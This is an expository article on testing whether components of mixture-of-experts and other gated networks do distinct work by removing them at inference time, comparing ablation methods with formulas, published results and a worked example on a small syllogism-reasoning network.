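# Removing gated components at inference time to test whether they do distinct work

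## Gated mixtures and what counts as a distinct function

A mixture of experts is a neural network, or a layer within one, in which a learned function sets how much each of several parallel sub-networks contributes to the output. The design dates from around 1990 and has become standard in large language models. Some small research networks use the same arrangement with short vectors of hidden units in place of sub-networks. Although the parts are separate, they may not do separate jobs. Researchers can test this by switching off a part in the trained network and measuring what gets worse, a method called ablation. This is a more direct test of what a part does than noting when it is in use.

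A component is one of the parallel parts of a gated mixture. An expert is a component of a mixture-of-experts layer, usually a small feed-forward network (one that passes its input through a few layers of units, without loops). A gated state is a component that is only a small hidden vector. The gate is the function that assigns weights to the components, and writers on language models usually call it the router.

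### The mixture formula and its origin

For an input x, component i computes an output Eᵢ(x), and the gate computes a number gᵢ(x), the component's gate weight. The output of the whole is the weighted sum

y = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

The simplest gate is a soft gate, which computes a score for each component, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, an operation called softmax. The resulting weights are all positive and sum to one, so every component contributes something on every input. *AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) uses a soft gate over five states of four units each in a small network that predicts how people spread their answers over nine possible responses to each of 64 classic syllogisms. The component with the highest weight on a given input is called the gate winner. With five components, the winner's weight may be barely above 0.2, and the other four then supply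 most of the mixture.

The idea that components might specialise goes back to Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They were concerned that when a single network learns several subtasks, weight changes that serve one subtask interfere with the others and slow learning. They wanted a gate that would allocate each training case to one or a few experts, so that errors on that case changed only those experts' weights.

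Whether this happens depends on the training error. Earlier systems compared the desired output d with the blend of all the experts' outputs, ‖d − Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ‖². Under that error each expert has to cancel whatever the others leave over, and Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that this coupling tends to produce solutions in which many experts share every case. Their remedy was to score each expert separately, as in Σᵢ gᵢ‖d − Eᵢ‖², so that each has to produce the whole answer by itself. The gate then shifts weight towards any expert whose error is below the weighted average. (In their simulations they used a logarithmic variant that worked better.)

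"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested the method on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. Each expert took two acoustic frequencies as input and could draw only one straight boundary. Different experts came to specialize in different pairs of easily confused vowels. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended with gate weights of practically zero. The mixtures classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same share as ordinary networks of similar size, but needed about half as many passes through the data.

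The training objective of most present-day language models scores the blended output and does not require any expert to have a distinct function. The 1991 argument about coupling should therefore apply, at least among experts that are active together, which is one reason to test for specialisation instead of assuming it.

### Top-k routing, load balancing and shared experts

A soft gate over thousands of components would take a lot of computation, since the network has to compute all of them. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the gate sparse using what is called top-k routing. The gate adds random noise to the scores, keeps the k highest, and sets the rest to minus infinity. Softmax then gives the components that were not kept a weight of exactly zero, so the network can skip them. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures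 in Large Language Models*, lists some of the proportions in use: for each token (a word or piece of a word), Kimi K2 uses 8 of the 384 routed experts in a layer, GPT-OSS-120B uses 4 of 128, and Qwen3-235B uses 8 of 128.

In these models the expert layer replaces the ordinary feed-forward layer of a transformer block, and its output is added to the vector that came in. If an expert is removed, the token's vector still passes to the next layer, but without that expert's contribution. Designs differ in when they apply softmax, which affects the remaining weights after a removal. Shazeer and colleagues apply it after choosing the k experts, so the selected experts' weights sum to one. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies it to all the experts first and then zeroes the weights outside the top k, so the selected experts' weights sum to less than one.

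Shazeer and colleagues observed that a sparse gate tends to settle on the same few experts, because the experts it picks early train faster and so get picked more. To counter this, they added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the total gate weight becomes more uneven across experts. Such measures are called load balancing, and they also keep the computing hardware evenly occupied. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that balances load mainly without an added loss term, but also uses a slight penalty against extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

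Designers impose even use across experts through load balancing, so even use is poor evidence that the experts have divided the work sensibly. Li makes the same point about low variation in load.

Tokens that go to different experts often need the same common knowledge, so several experts end up learning it. To reduce this duplication, Dai and colleagues used a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing and, in principle, leaves the routed experts free to learn narrower material. Some designs gate the shared expert too. *FPMoE* (Pham, Lang and Le-Cong, 2026) places one beside three experts for the programming languages Haskell, OCaml and Scala, and scales its output by a learned number between zero and one. DeepSeek-V4 still uses a shared expert, but Qwen3-235B has none.

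### Loss, nats and perplexity

In language models, the damage from removing a component is usually measured by the loss on held-out text. The loss is the average of −log P over all tokens, where P is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. One extra nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, and a tenth of a nat raises it by about 10%.

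Dai and colleagues took a trained model with two billion parameters, in which each token passes through one shared expert and 7 of 63 routed experts. They disabled the shared expert and let the router choose an eighth routed expert, so that the amount of computation stayed the same. Loss on the Pile, a large text collection, rose from 1.808 to 2.414 nats, which raises perplexity from about 6.1 to 11.2. The altered model was worse than a conventional model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same data, which had a loss of 2.060.

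### Four things "specialised" can mean

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, call the nature of expert specialisation controversial. Part of the controversy comes from the word, which covers at least four claims:

1. Selection: the gate picks the component, or gives it more weight, for certain inputs.
2. Difference: the component's output differs from what the other components would produce for the same input.
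3. Need: the model does worse without the component.
4. Selective need: the model does much worse on one task without the component, and little or no worse on others.

Selection is the easiest to observe, but also the easiest to read too much into. The first few blocks of *DeepSeek-V4* use a fixed hash of the token's identity to assign experts. Each expert therefore serves a definite set of tokens before it has learned anything, so the assignment cannot be evidence of what it later computes. For learned routers, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router is a linear map from the token's hidden vector to the scores, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar experts. They argue that selection patterns reflect how the model has arranged its internal representations, which need not match the topics a human reader would identify.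 In one open model, they traced the word "apple" through an everyday text and a text about code. The first layer sent it to largely the same experts in both, and the overlap shrank in later layers as context changed the vector.

Zhou and colleagues add that an expert may be too coarse a unit. They scored every neuron inside the experts of six models by the size of its contribution, taking the gate weight into account, and kept the top 6.25% for each subject area. Two samples from the same area shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different areas. But the neurons for any one area lay in experts that also held neurons for others. An expert that receives more medical text than its neighbours can therefore also contribute substantially to mathematics, and removing it would remove both contributions.

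Components are functionally distinct if they compute different things, which separate wiring does not guarantee. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports experiments that varied the number of connections between sub-networks and measured functional specialisation in three ways. Two of the measures began to rise only when a standard index of structural modularity passed 0.49. At 0.35, which already counts as highly modular, networks could show little or no specialisation on any of the three measures.

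An expert can also differ from the others without being needed. Two experts may compute different things that are equally useful to the layers above, or several other experts may together cover what one of them did. Redundancy is this ability of the remaining components to compensate for a missing one. When redundancy is high, an expert can have a distinctive output and a frequently active gate and still be dispensable.

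Finally, a component can be needed without being needed selectively, for one task more than others. The shared expert in the experiment by Dai and colleagues is plainly needed, but we would also expect loss on general text to rise after removing any part that every task uses. Showing selective need requires measuring both the on-target effect, which is the damage to the task the component supposedly serves, and the off-target effect on other tasks. The fullest version tests for double dissociation, in which removing each of two components damages a different task.

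Ablation tests whether a model needs a component, and measuring several tasks separately tests whether it needs the component for some tasks more than others. Finding out whether the gate selects the component requires examining the gate, and finding out whether the component does something different from the others requires comparing their outputs. If removing a component has no effect, the model could manage without it on the material tested, but this does not rule out that the gate selects it or that its output is different.

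### Removing a part and training without it

Machine-learning papers use "ablation" for two procedures. In inference-time ablation, the researcher removes a component from a trained model and runs the rest with no further training. In the other procedure, the researcher trains a new model without the component and compares it with the original design. Most ablation studies that developers use to justify an architecture involve this kind of retraining.

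*One Model, Two Roles* (Shen, Su and Kyrillidis, 2026) applies something close to both procedures to the same network. The model solves Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles with 17 given digits, by repeatedly applying one small transformer to two hidden states. Only one state receives the encoded puzzle directly, at each of its updates. No gate mixes the states, so the model is not a mixture of experts, but the contrast between the two procedures still applies. Decoding the states partway through a solution showed a difference in the sense used above, since the state without direct input always gave a completely filled grid, while the other gave a grid with some blank cells whose positions changed.

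They then trained a single-state version with the same schedule of updates with and without the puzzle. It solved 51.1% of the test puzzles, against 60.0% for the two-state model, averaged over five training runs each. A two-state version in which both states received the puzzle reached only 52.1%, so the second state was of little use by itself. The gain of about nine points appeared when the network had two states and the two kinds of update differed.

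The other experiment kept the trained two-state model unchanged but froze one state, holding it at a fixed value while the other continued to update. Freezing either state reduced accuracy from 55.1% to 0% on the same subset of puzzles. This happened even though freezing is gentler than deletion in one respect, since the frozen state still holds a value.

Retraining the network with only one state lowers accuracy by nine points, to 51.1%, while freezing either state in the trained two-state network lowers it to zero. These results measure different things. Retraining shows what the design makes possible, since a network trained with one state can learn another way to solve most of the same share of puzzles. Freezing shows how this particular network works, including how badly its remaining parts tolerate a change that never arose in training, when both states were updated. It doesn't show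 how well a different network would do without the second state, and the 51.1% doesn't show what either state does in the network that has both. The accuracy figures after freezing also show that the network needs both states, but not that the states do different work, because freezing either one gave the same result. The evidence that their roles differed came from other measurements, including the decoded grids and the network's attention. When the network updated the state that receives the puzzle, each cell drew more heavily on cells in its own row, column or box than when the network updated the other state.

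Shared experts show the same gap between removing a component and training without it. When Dai and colleagues removed one from a finished model, loss rose by 0.6 nats. Yet *OLMoE* (2024) reports that models trained from the start with and without a shared expert performed similarly, with a slight advantage for the one without. *EMO* (2026), however, lists a shared expert among three changes that together let its baseline model, trained on one trillion tokens, beat OLMoE, trained on five trillion. This disagreement matters to a developer choosing the next architecture, but it has no bearing on whether the shared expert in Dai and colleagues' model was doing essential work, because the routed experts in that model had never had to learn to do that work.

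## Ways of removing a component from a trained model

A researcher who removes a component from a trained model must choose what the rest of the network receives in its place: nothing, a larger share of the other components, a component the gate did not select, or a typical value of the missing output. These choices can lead to different rankings of the same components, so a report that removing a component damaged a model is incomplete unless it names the method.

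### Setting the output to zero

The simplest method computes everything as usual, including the gate weights, and replaces the output Eⱼ of component j with zero. The mixture y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ loses one term, so its change is

Δy = −gⱼEⱼ

Zeroing component j leaves the other weights unchanged, so under a soft gate they sum to 1 − gⱼ instead of 1. The resulting change in the mixture's output depends only on the removed component's own weight and output. If two components have equal weights and identical outputs, zeroing either one shifts the mixture by that component's full weighted output, even though the other could replace it.

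Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, zero one active expert at one token at a time in language models. The zeroed expert adds nothing to the token's vector, but zero may not be a neutral value for the later layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how necessary particular parts of a language model are for particular tasks, points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. If an expert adds much the same vector to every token it handles, the later layers will have adapted to that vector during training. Zeroing the expert removes that shared vector along with whatever the expert computed about the particular token.

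### Renormalising a soft gate

With a soft gate, a researcher can divide the remaining weights by 1 − gⱼ so that they again sum to one. Anthony does this for the five gated states. The new output is

y′ = (y − gⱼEⱼ) / (1 − gⱼ)

and subtracting y gives

Δy = [y − gⱼEⱼ − (1 − gⱼ)y] / (1 − gⱼ) = gⱼ(y − Eⱼ) / (1 − gⱼ)

This is zero when Eⱼ equals y. Since y is a weighted average that includes Eⱼ, the two can be equal only if the weighted average of the other components is also Eⱼ. Rescaling their weights to sum to one then reproduces the original output exactly.

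The factor gⱼ/(1 − gⱼ) is about 0.11 when the weight is 0.1, 1 when it is 0.5, and 9 when it is 0.9. For a given gap between the component and the mixture, the change therefore grows steeply as gⱼ nears one. It doesn't grow without limit, because a component with nearly all the weight pulls the mixture towards itself and so narrows the gap. We can see this by writing Rⱼ for the weighted average of the other components. Then y = gⱼEⱼ + (1 − gⱼ)Rⱼ, and the same change becomes

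Δy = gⱼ(Rⱼ − Eⱼ)

As gⱼ approaches one, the change approaches the whole difference between the component and the rest.

In this form, renormalising replaces the component's output with the weighted average of the others' outputs on the same input. This tests the others harshly when gⱼ is large. If gⱼ is 0.9, renormalising multiplies every other weight by ten, but training put little pressure on those components to produce a good answer by themselves on an input where they had so little weight. If the gate puts all its weight on one component, as it does when k is one and softmax follows the selection, the other weights are all zero and can't be renormalised, so the researcher needs another method.

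### A numerical example

If three components have gate weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and outputs 2, 1 and 5, the mixture is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 2.

| Component removed | Gate weight | Output | Change in y after zeroing | Change in y after renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.33 |

Component 1 has the largest gate weight. Zeroing it changes the output more than zeroing either of the others, but removing it and renormalising the remaining weights leaves the output unchanged, because the weighted average of the other two, at weights of 0.75 and 0.25, is also 2. Component 2 has the smallest effect under zeroing and the largest under renormalising. Component 3 has a third of component 2's weight, but zeroing it has a larger effect because its output is five times as large.

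Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The zeroing column shows how much a component contributes to the sum, because zeroing removes it and leaves the rest unchanged. Renormalising also amplifies the remaining components, so that column shows whether they could have made up for its absence.

The exact zero for component 1 is a coincidence of this input. Real components output vectors, so removing one would go unnoticed only if the others matched it in every dimension on most inputs. A change in y also does not always mean damage. If the best output here were 2.4, removing component 2 and renormalising would improve the result.

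### Masking the router score

Under top-k routing, a researcher can act one step earlier and prevent the router from selecting the expert. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, set the scores of the experts they want to remove to minus infinity before the selection. The router still selects k experts, so it uses the next-ranked expert instead. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes a permanent version, used to shrink models, that deletes the experts and their rows in the router but keeps k the same. The router then selects from the remaining experts exactly as it would under a mask. Masking saves no memory, but the researcher can switch it on and off between prompts.

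Let a be the weight that the substitute receives, and Eₛ its output. If the selected weights sum to one both before and after, the change is

Δy = gⱼ(Rⱼ − Eⱼ) + a(Eₛ − Rⱼ)

The first term is the effect of renormalising, and the second is the effect of adding the replacement component. In the example, suppose the three components are the top three of a larger set, and a fourth, with an output of 4, has half the unnormalised weight of component 3. Masking component 1 now changes y by +0.22, masking component 2 by +0.53 and masking component 3 by −0.21. Masking the gate winner, component 1, has an effect again, but only because component 4 replaces it.

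Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, analyse the same operation as a source of error in compressed models. They divide the error into one part from substituting another expert and one from rescaling the experts that remain. They expect substitution to dominate, since rescaling changes the size of the remaining experts' combined contribution but not its direction. Because the replacement had a lower score than the removed expert, the substitution error is at most gⱼ times the sum of the two experts' output sizes. Removing one expert should therefore disturb the layer only slightly in a model that combines many experts with small weights. It directly affects only tokens that would have used that expert.

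Masking compares an expert with the model's own next choice. If the router ranks two near-duplicate experts next to each other, masking either one will have little effect, whereas zeroing either one would show a loss. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes that forcing an expert on is a stronger intervention than switching one off, because it uses up one of the few active places, while switching one off removes one option among many. The paper also tries a softer way of switching experts off, which lowers an expert's score by a multiple of the standard deviation of the layer's scores. This makes the expert less likely to be active but does not guarantee that it will be inactive.

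Researchers differ on how low to set a masked expert's score. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) sets it just below the lowest score in the layer, then lets the model recompute softmax, the selection and the normalisation. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, set it equal to the lowest score. They say a hugely negative value would make softmax flatten the differences among the remaining experts. This does not follow from their gate formula, in which the model rescales the selected weights to sum to one. The ratio of two selected experts' weights is then e raised to the difference between their scores, so the removed expert's score does not affect it.

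Choosing between a score of minus infinity and a low finite score has a small effect in designs that apply softmax to all the experts and do not rescale afterwards, as in DeepSeekMoE. A score of minus infinity redistributes all of the removed expert's softmax weight among the other experts, selected or not, while a low finite score leaves it with a very small weight. Zeroing the expert's output in such a model would leave the other experts' weights unchanged. A study of a top-k model therefore needs to report whether it masked the score or zeroed the output, and whether the model applies softmax before or after selecting experts.

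### Replacing the output with a typical value

A researcher can also keep the component's gate weight and replace its output with some value c that does not depend on the current input. The change is then

Δy = gⱼ(c − Eⱼ)

Zeroing is the special case where c is zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another randomly drawn input. If component 3 in the example outputs 4 on average, mean ablation replaces its 5 with 4 and changes y by only −0.1.

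Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask which replacement gives the fairest measure of importance. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes what the component had computed about the input, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers, by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Their proposal is to use the constant that does the least damage:

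c\* = the value of c that minimises the average loss of the altered model, measured against the intact model's own predictions

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, c\*. A random replacement chooses among constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses, which cannot be lower than the loss of c\*. If one of these replacements does more damage than c\*, the extra damage must come from spoofing, since c\* contains no more information about the current input than they do.

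One test of optimal ablation used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation added 11.1% as much loss as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 33.0% as much as substituting the mean. On this task, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement value. The components were attention heads and feed-forward blocks in a small model without experts, so the percentages may not carry over to gated mixtures.

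The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a task-specific reference method, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence that has different names. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zeroing.

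There is no formula for c\*, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate functions inside models, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early when the loss on separate data no longer improves. It minimises the loss against the correct answers instead of the intact model's predictions, so the constant could in principle make the altered model better than the original. For a language model with thousands of experts, a separate search for each would take a lot of compute.

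Optimal ablation can miss specialisation. If an expert adds the same vector to every Arabic token and researchers fit the replacement constant on Arabic text, they will find that vector and conclude that the expert is unimportant for Arabic, even though the model may depend on the vector to keep writing in Arabic. Replacing the expert's output with its mean over Arabic text has the same problem, but a mean over general text would avoid it. With sparse routing, researchers must also decide which tokens to average over. The tokens that the router sends to the expert seem the natural choice, since the expert's output on other tokens never reaches the rest of the model.

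Renormalising differs from all of these methods because its replacement, Rⱼ, depends on the input. The remaining components may have computed the same information about the input as the missing one, and renormalising lets them supply it. A substitute expert can do the same under masking. Removing a component can therefore have a small effect under either method but a large effect under mean or optimal ablation, which withhold the component's information without strengthening any other component.

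### Permuting the router

The router can also be disrupted while every expert stays in place. The router's linear map has one row of numbers for each expert. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, shuffle the rows in one layer at a time, so that each expert gets the scores meant for another. Every token still has the same number of active experts and the same set of gate weights, but the weights now go to other experts. If π(i) is the expert that receives the weight meant for expert i, the output changes by

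Δy = Σᵢ gᵢ(E_π(i) − Eᵢ)

This is zero if the experts are interchangeable. In the three-component example, giving the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to components 2, 3 and 1 produces 2.3, while giving them to components 3, 1 and 2 produces 3.7. The result can therefore depend heavily on which shuffle the researcher draws, although averaging over many experts and tokens should reduce this dependence.

Li and colleagues used the test to check whether a new training method had made experts less alike. The method adds a term to the training loss that rewards the router for using different experts for different kinds of text. They trained models with 15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese and mathematical text, with 96 experts in each of 16 layers and 8 active per token. One model used the usual loss, another added the new term with the three sources as labels, and another added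 the term with 49 finer topic labels. They then shuffled each layer's router and measured the rise in perplexity on 1,000 held-out samples from each source.

Perplexity rose in every model, whichever layer Li and colleagues shuffled, so the experts were not interchangeable in any layer. The rise was very uneven across layers, with peaks at layers 0, 4 and 14. The models trained with the extra term mostly had larger rises than the ordinary model, especially at these peaks, and the model with 49 topic labels had by far the largest rise at layer 4. Starting perplexity does not explain these larger rises. Li and colleagues report that the extra term lowered the ordinary language-modelling loss, and the same increase in loss, measured in nats, raises perplexity less when the starting perplexity is lower.

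They interpret a large rise as a sign that experts have unique roles. That is reasonable for the layer as a whole, but the test doesn't show what any one expert does or which tasks need it. It also gives experts tokens they rarely or never handled in training. An expert may produce a poor output on such tokens because they are unfamiliar, even if a little training on them would have made it a good replacement. This applies especially to the models with the extra term, which were trained to keep different kinds of text apart. The shuffle also keeps tokens that shared an expert together, so it changes which expert each group of tokens goes to but not the groups themselves.

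### Inputs that later layers never saw in training

Every method so far can give later layers an input unlike any they received in training. In the numerical example, the outputs are 2, 1 and 5 and the weights are positive and sum to one, so the mixture must lie between 1 and 5. Zeroing component 1 gives 0.8, which no setting of the gate could have produced. Renormalising keeps the mixture within the range, but the combination may still be one the gate would never produce. In a language model, the routers in later layers also receive the altered vector and may select different experts, so the measured damage includes the effects of any such changes.

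Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that combining values from a model's normal states can produce a state that is not normal. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius r. Taking the horizontal coordinate from a state at the right edge and the vertical coordinate from one at the top edge gives a point about 1.41r from the centre, which is outside the disc. They also examined three common ways of altering a model's internal states, and all three shifted the states away from their normal distribution. None of the three was expert removal, but removing an expert also leaves a model with a combination of parts that it would not normally produce.

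Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if changes in that direction do not affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates normally inactive pathways or changes behaviour in ways the experiment does not test. Which label applies depends on the claim being tested. A breakdown caused by unusual inputs is a relevant result if a researcher only wants to know whether the model can run without an expert, but it confounds a test of whether the expert computes something the task requires.

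In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that an altered state's distance from normal ones was a poor guide to whether an intervention had produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, so Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions relied on them. They then tested whether distance could distinguish these interventions from others that had also produced the expected answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task.

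In a better test, Liu and Chen held each unit in later layers within its normal range and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of units was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range, so the problem may be uncommon in practice, at least in the form this test can detect.

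These experiments were meant to produce a particular answer, whereas ablation is used to look for damage. The corresponding risk is that the model fails for a reason unrelated to what the component does. A small shift in the layer's output does not rule this out. A more practical safeguard is to repeat the removal with another method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does this by running its main experiments with zeroing and then again with mean ablation. If the damage appears only with zeroing, the zero value is a more likely cause than the loss of the component.

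### Checking the implementation

Software errors can look like redundancy or specialisation. If a mask fails to take effect, the expert will seem dispensable, and if the mask stays on after the experiment, every later comparison will be wrong. Salomone and colleagues checked for leaked routing by counting how often the router still selected the masked experts, and the count fell from thousands to zero. Leaks are a particular risk when a researcher masks many experts with low but finite scores. *Routes of Reasoning* specifies that at least k experts must remain eligible, because otherwise the router will fill the remaining slots with masked experts. Masking the router also leaves any shared expert running, so a researcher who wants to remove one has to do it separately.

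Engmann and colleagues ran four checks on each of their three models before collecting data:

1. The average loss computed by their own code had to match the loss reported by the standard software library, to within 0.01 at reduced numerical precision or 0.0001 at full precision.
2. They measured the loss at one position before the ablation, during it and after clearing it. The first and last values had to agree to within 0.001. A larger gap would indicate a leftover hook, which is a piece of code attached to a layer to change its output.
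3. Across 100 positions in a text, more than half had to have distinct losses. Near-identical values would suggest that the code was reading the same position repeatedly.
4. Removing an expert had to change the loss more at a position where the expert was active than at one where it was not.

All three models passed. The last check is stricter when an expert is zeroed at a single token, because the formula gives an inactive expert a gate weight of zero, so removing it should change nothing. This does not hold when a mask covers a whole text. Attention carries information forward from earlier tokens, so removing an expert can affect a token that never used it if an earlier token did.

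Stored computation can cause a similar leak. Software for running language models often saves its results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. Bandarkar and colleagues had to turn this feature off to record router scores with hooks. In an ablation, reusing results saved from the intact model would mean that part of the text was processed with the component still in place, which would make the component look less important than it is.

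## A worked case: five gated states in a small reasoning network

The network in Anthony's study of syllogisms has only five gated states, so one table can show how often the gate favours each state and what happens when that state is removed. The two measures agree about some states and disagree sharply about others.

### The task and the network

A syllogism gives two premises that link three groups, A, B and C, and asks what follows about A and C. Each premise takes one of four forms, which logicians abbreviate as A ("all"), I ("some"), E ("no") and O ("some are not"). The groups can be ordered within the premises in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 pairs of premises. A conclusion can take any of the four forms and run from A to C or from C to A, which makes nine possible responses when "nothing follows" is included. The response that matters most below is Oac, "some A are not C".

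The human data come from six experiments pooled in *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012), in which students in the United States and Italy drew their own conclusions from all 64 pairs. Given "All B are A" and "Some B are not C", 54% drew the valid conclusion Oac and 14% said that nothing followed. For 37 of the 64 pairs, no definite conclusion about A and C is valid, though many people draw one anyway. Anthony trained the network to reproduce these proportions, including the mistakes, so a high score means that the network predicts people's answers well, not that it reasons correctly.

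The network receives each syllogism as 29 numbers encoding the two premises, and processes them in two pathways that don't exchange information. The "intuition" pathway has four hidden units and 165 parameters. The "deliberation" pathway has 470 parameters and contains the five four-unit states and their soft gate. Both learn to match the same human proportions. Their names come from a psychological theory in which people form a quick first answer and then look for counterexamples, but Anthony cautions that the deliberation pathway doesn't search for counterexamples.

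In five-fold cross-validation, where every syllogism is held out once, the deliberation pathway's predictions correlated at 0.815 with the human proportions, against 0.727 for the intuition pathway. An ordinary network with 2,505 parameters reached 0.711, but the difference between it and the deliberation pathway was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). These results compare separately trained models or pathways, so they don't show what any of the five states does.

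### Gate wins and ablation damage

For the ablations, Anthony used a single run with 51 training syllogisms and 13 test syllogisms. With all five states in place, the deliberation pathway had a test correlation of 0.8475 and a root-mean-square error (the typical gap between a predicted and a human proportion) of 0.0946. Anthony then removed one state at a time, renormalised the remaining gate weights and ran the test items again without retraining.

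| State | Gate wins, 51 training items | Gate wins, 13 test items | Test correlation after removal | Drop in correlation | Test error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 0.7331 | 0.1143 | 0.1310 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0.7384 | 0.1091 | 0.1292 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8474 | 0.0000 | 0.0946 |
| 4 | 22 | 11 | 0.2642 | 0.5833 | 0.2700 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5519 | 0.2956 | 0.1796 |

How often a state has the highest gate weight is not a reliable guide to its importance. State 4 has the highest weight on 11 of the 13 test items, and removing it does by far the most damage. States 3 and 5 never have the highest weight. Removing state 3 changes almost nothing, but removing state 5 does 0.2956 of damage, more than the damage from removing state 1 and the damage from removing state 2 added together.

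Part of the mismatch comes from the small test set. State 5 wins 10 of the 51 training items, so the gate does favour it for some syllogisms. If the 13 test items were a random draw from the 64, a state with ten wins in total would have none among them about 8% of the time. Ranking the states by training wins gives the same order as ranking them by damage, except that states 1 and 5 are swapped. Counting wins on the test items alone would have put state 5 level with state 3, which the network can do without.

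### How a state that never wins can matter

Under a soft gate, a state can have nearly half the total weight on an item and still not win it. Suppose one state has a weight of 0.40 on an item, a second has 0.35, and the other three share the remaining 0.25. The second state supplies more than a third of the mixture, but its win count doesn't increase. If this happens on all 13 items, the second state has no wins, although its weights add up to 4.55. A state with a weight of 0.9 on one item and 0.02 on each of the others has one win, but its weights add up to only 1.14.

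The damage from removing a state also depends on how far its output is from the average of the others, because renormalising replaces its output with that average. State 5 might therefore have moderate weights on many test items, or smaller weights and an unusual output. The win counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. The gate weights, which Anthony plots for each test item, are a better way to check the first.

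State 1 shows why the runners-up can matter even on items where a state wins. On its own, it gives Oac an average probability of about 0.99 on the training items. Yet in Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's data, no more than 62% of participants answered Oac to any syllogism. State 1 alone would therefore be wrong about every syllogism in the set, including those whose most common answer is Oac. The network can match people's answers only by mixing State 1's output with that of other states in the right proportions.

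Removing state 3 changed almost nothing, which suggests that it was idle on these items. A state with almost no weight can be removed without consequence, whatever it outputs. Anthony calls state 3 "functionally redundant", but the result doesn't show that other states have taken over its work.

### Five more runs

Anthony repeated the training with five random seeds. Each seed changed both the network's starting weights and the choice of training and test syllogisms.

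| Seed | Test correlation | Gain over intuition | Most frequent winner on test items | States that never win, in training or test | Oac-leaning state | Most damaging removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8739 | 0.1688 | 2 | 3, 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8072 | 0.0781 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8141 | 0.0535 | 1 | 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.8061 | 0.1077 | 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8372 | 0.0111 | 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 4 |

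In the main run and in seeds 1, 4 and 5, the state that wins the gate most often is also the most damaging one to remove. That is four runs out of six, whereas picking one of the five states at random would be right about one time in five. The most frequent winner therefore gives some information about importance, but in seeds 2 and 3 a different state was the most damaging to remove.

In seed 3, the more striking of the two runs, state 5 never has the highest weight on any of the 64 syllogisms, so a small or unlucky test set can't explain its lack of wins. Yet removing it does more damage than removing any other state, including state 1, which wins the most test items. Anthony calls states like state 5 "dead", meaning only that they never win. Anyone who took the label literally and deleted the dead states to shrink the network would have removed state 5.

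The role each state number refers to changes from run to run, because nothing distinguishes state 1 from state 4 before training. Runs therefore have to be compared by role, not by number. *PRISM* (2026) trains a mixture of experts to learn from several existing vision models, called teachers. It uses an algorithm to find the best overall one-to-one pairing of experts from different seeds, then compares which teachers' material goes to which experts. The same broad pattern reappeared in each seed, and the division was sharper in the early and middle layers than in the deepest one. Matching somewhat overstates the similarity, because even unrelated sets of experts look more alike once the best of many pairings has been chosen, and five states allow 120 pairings.

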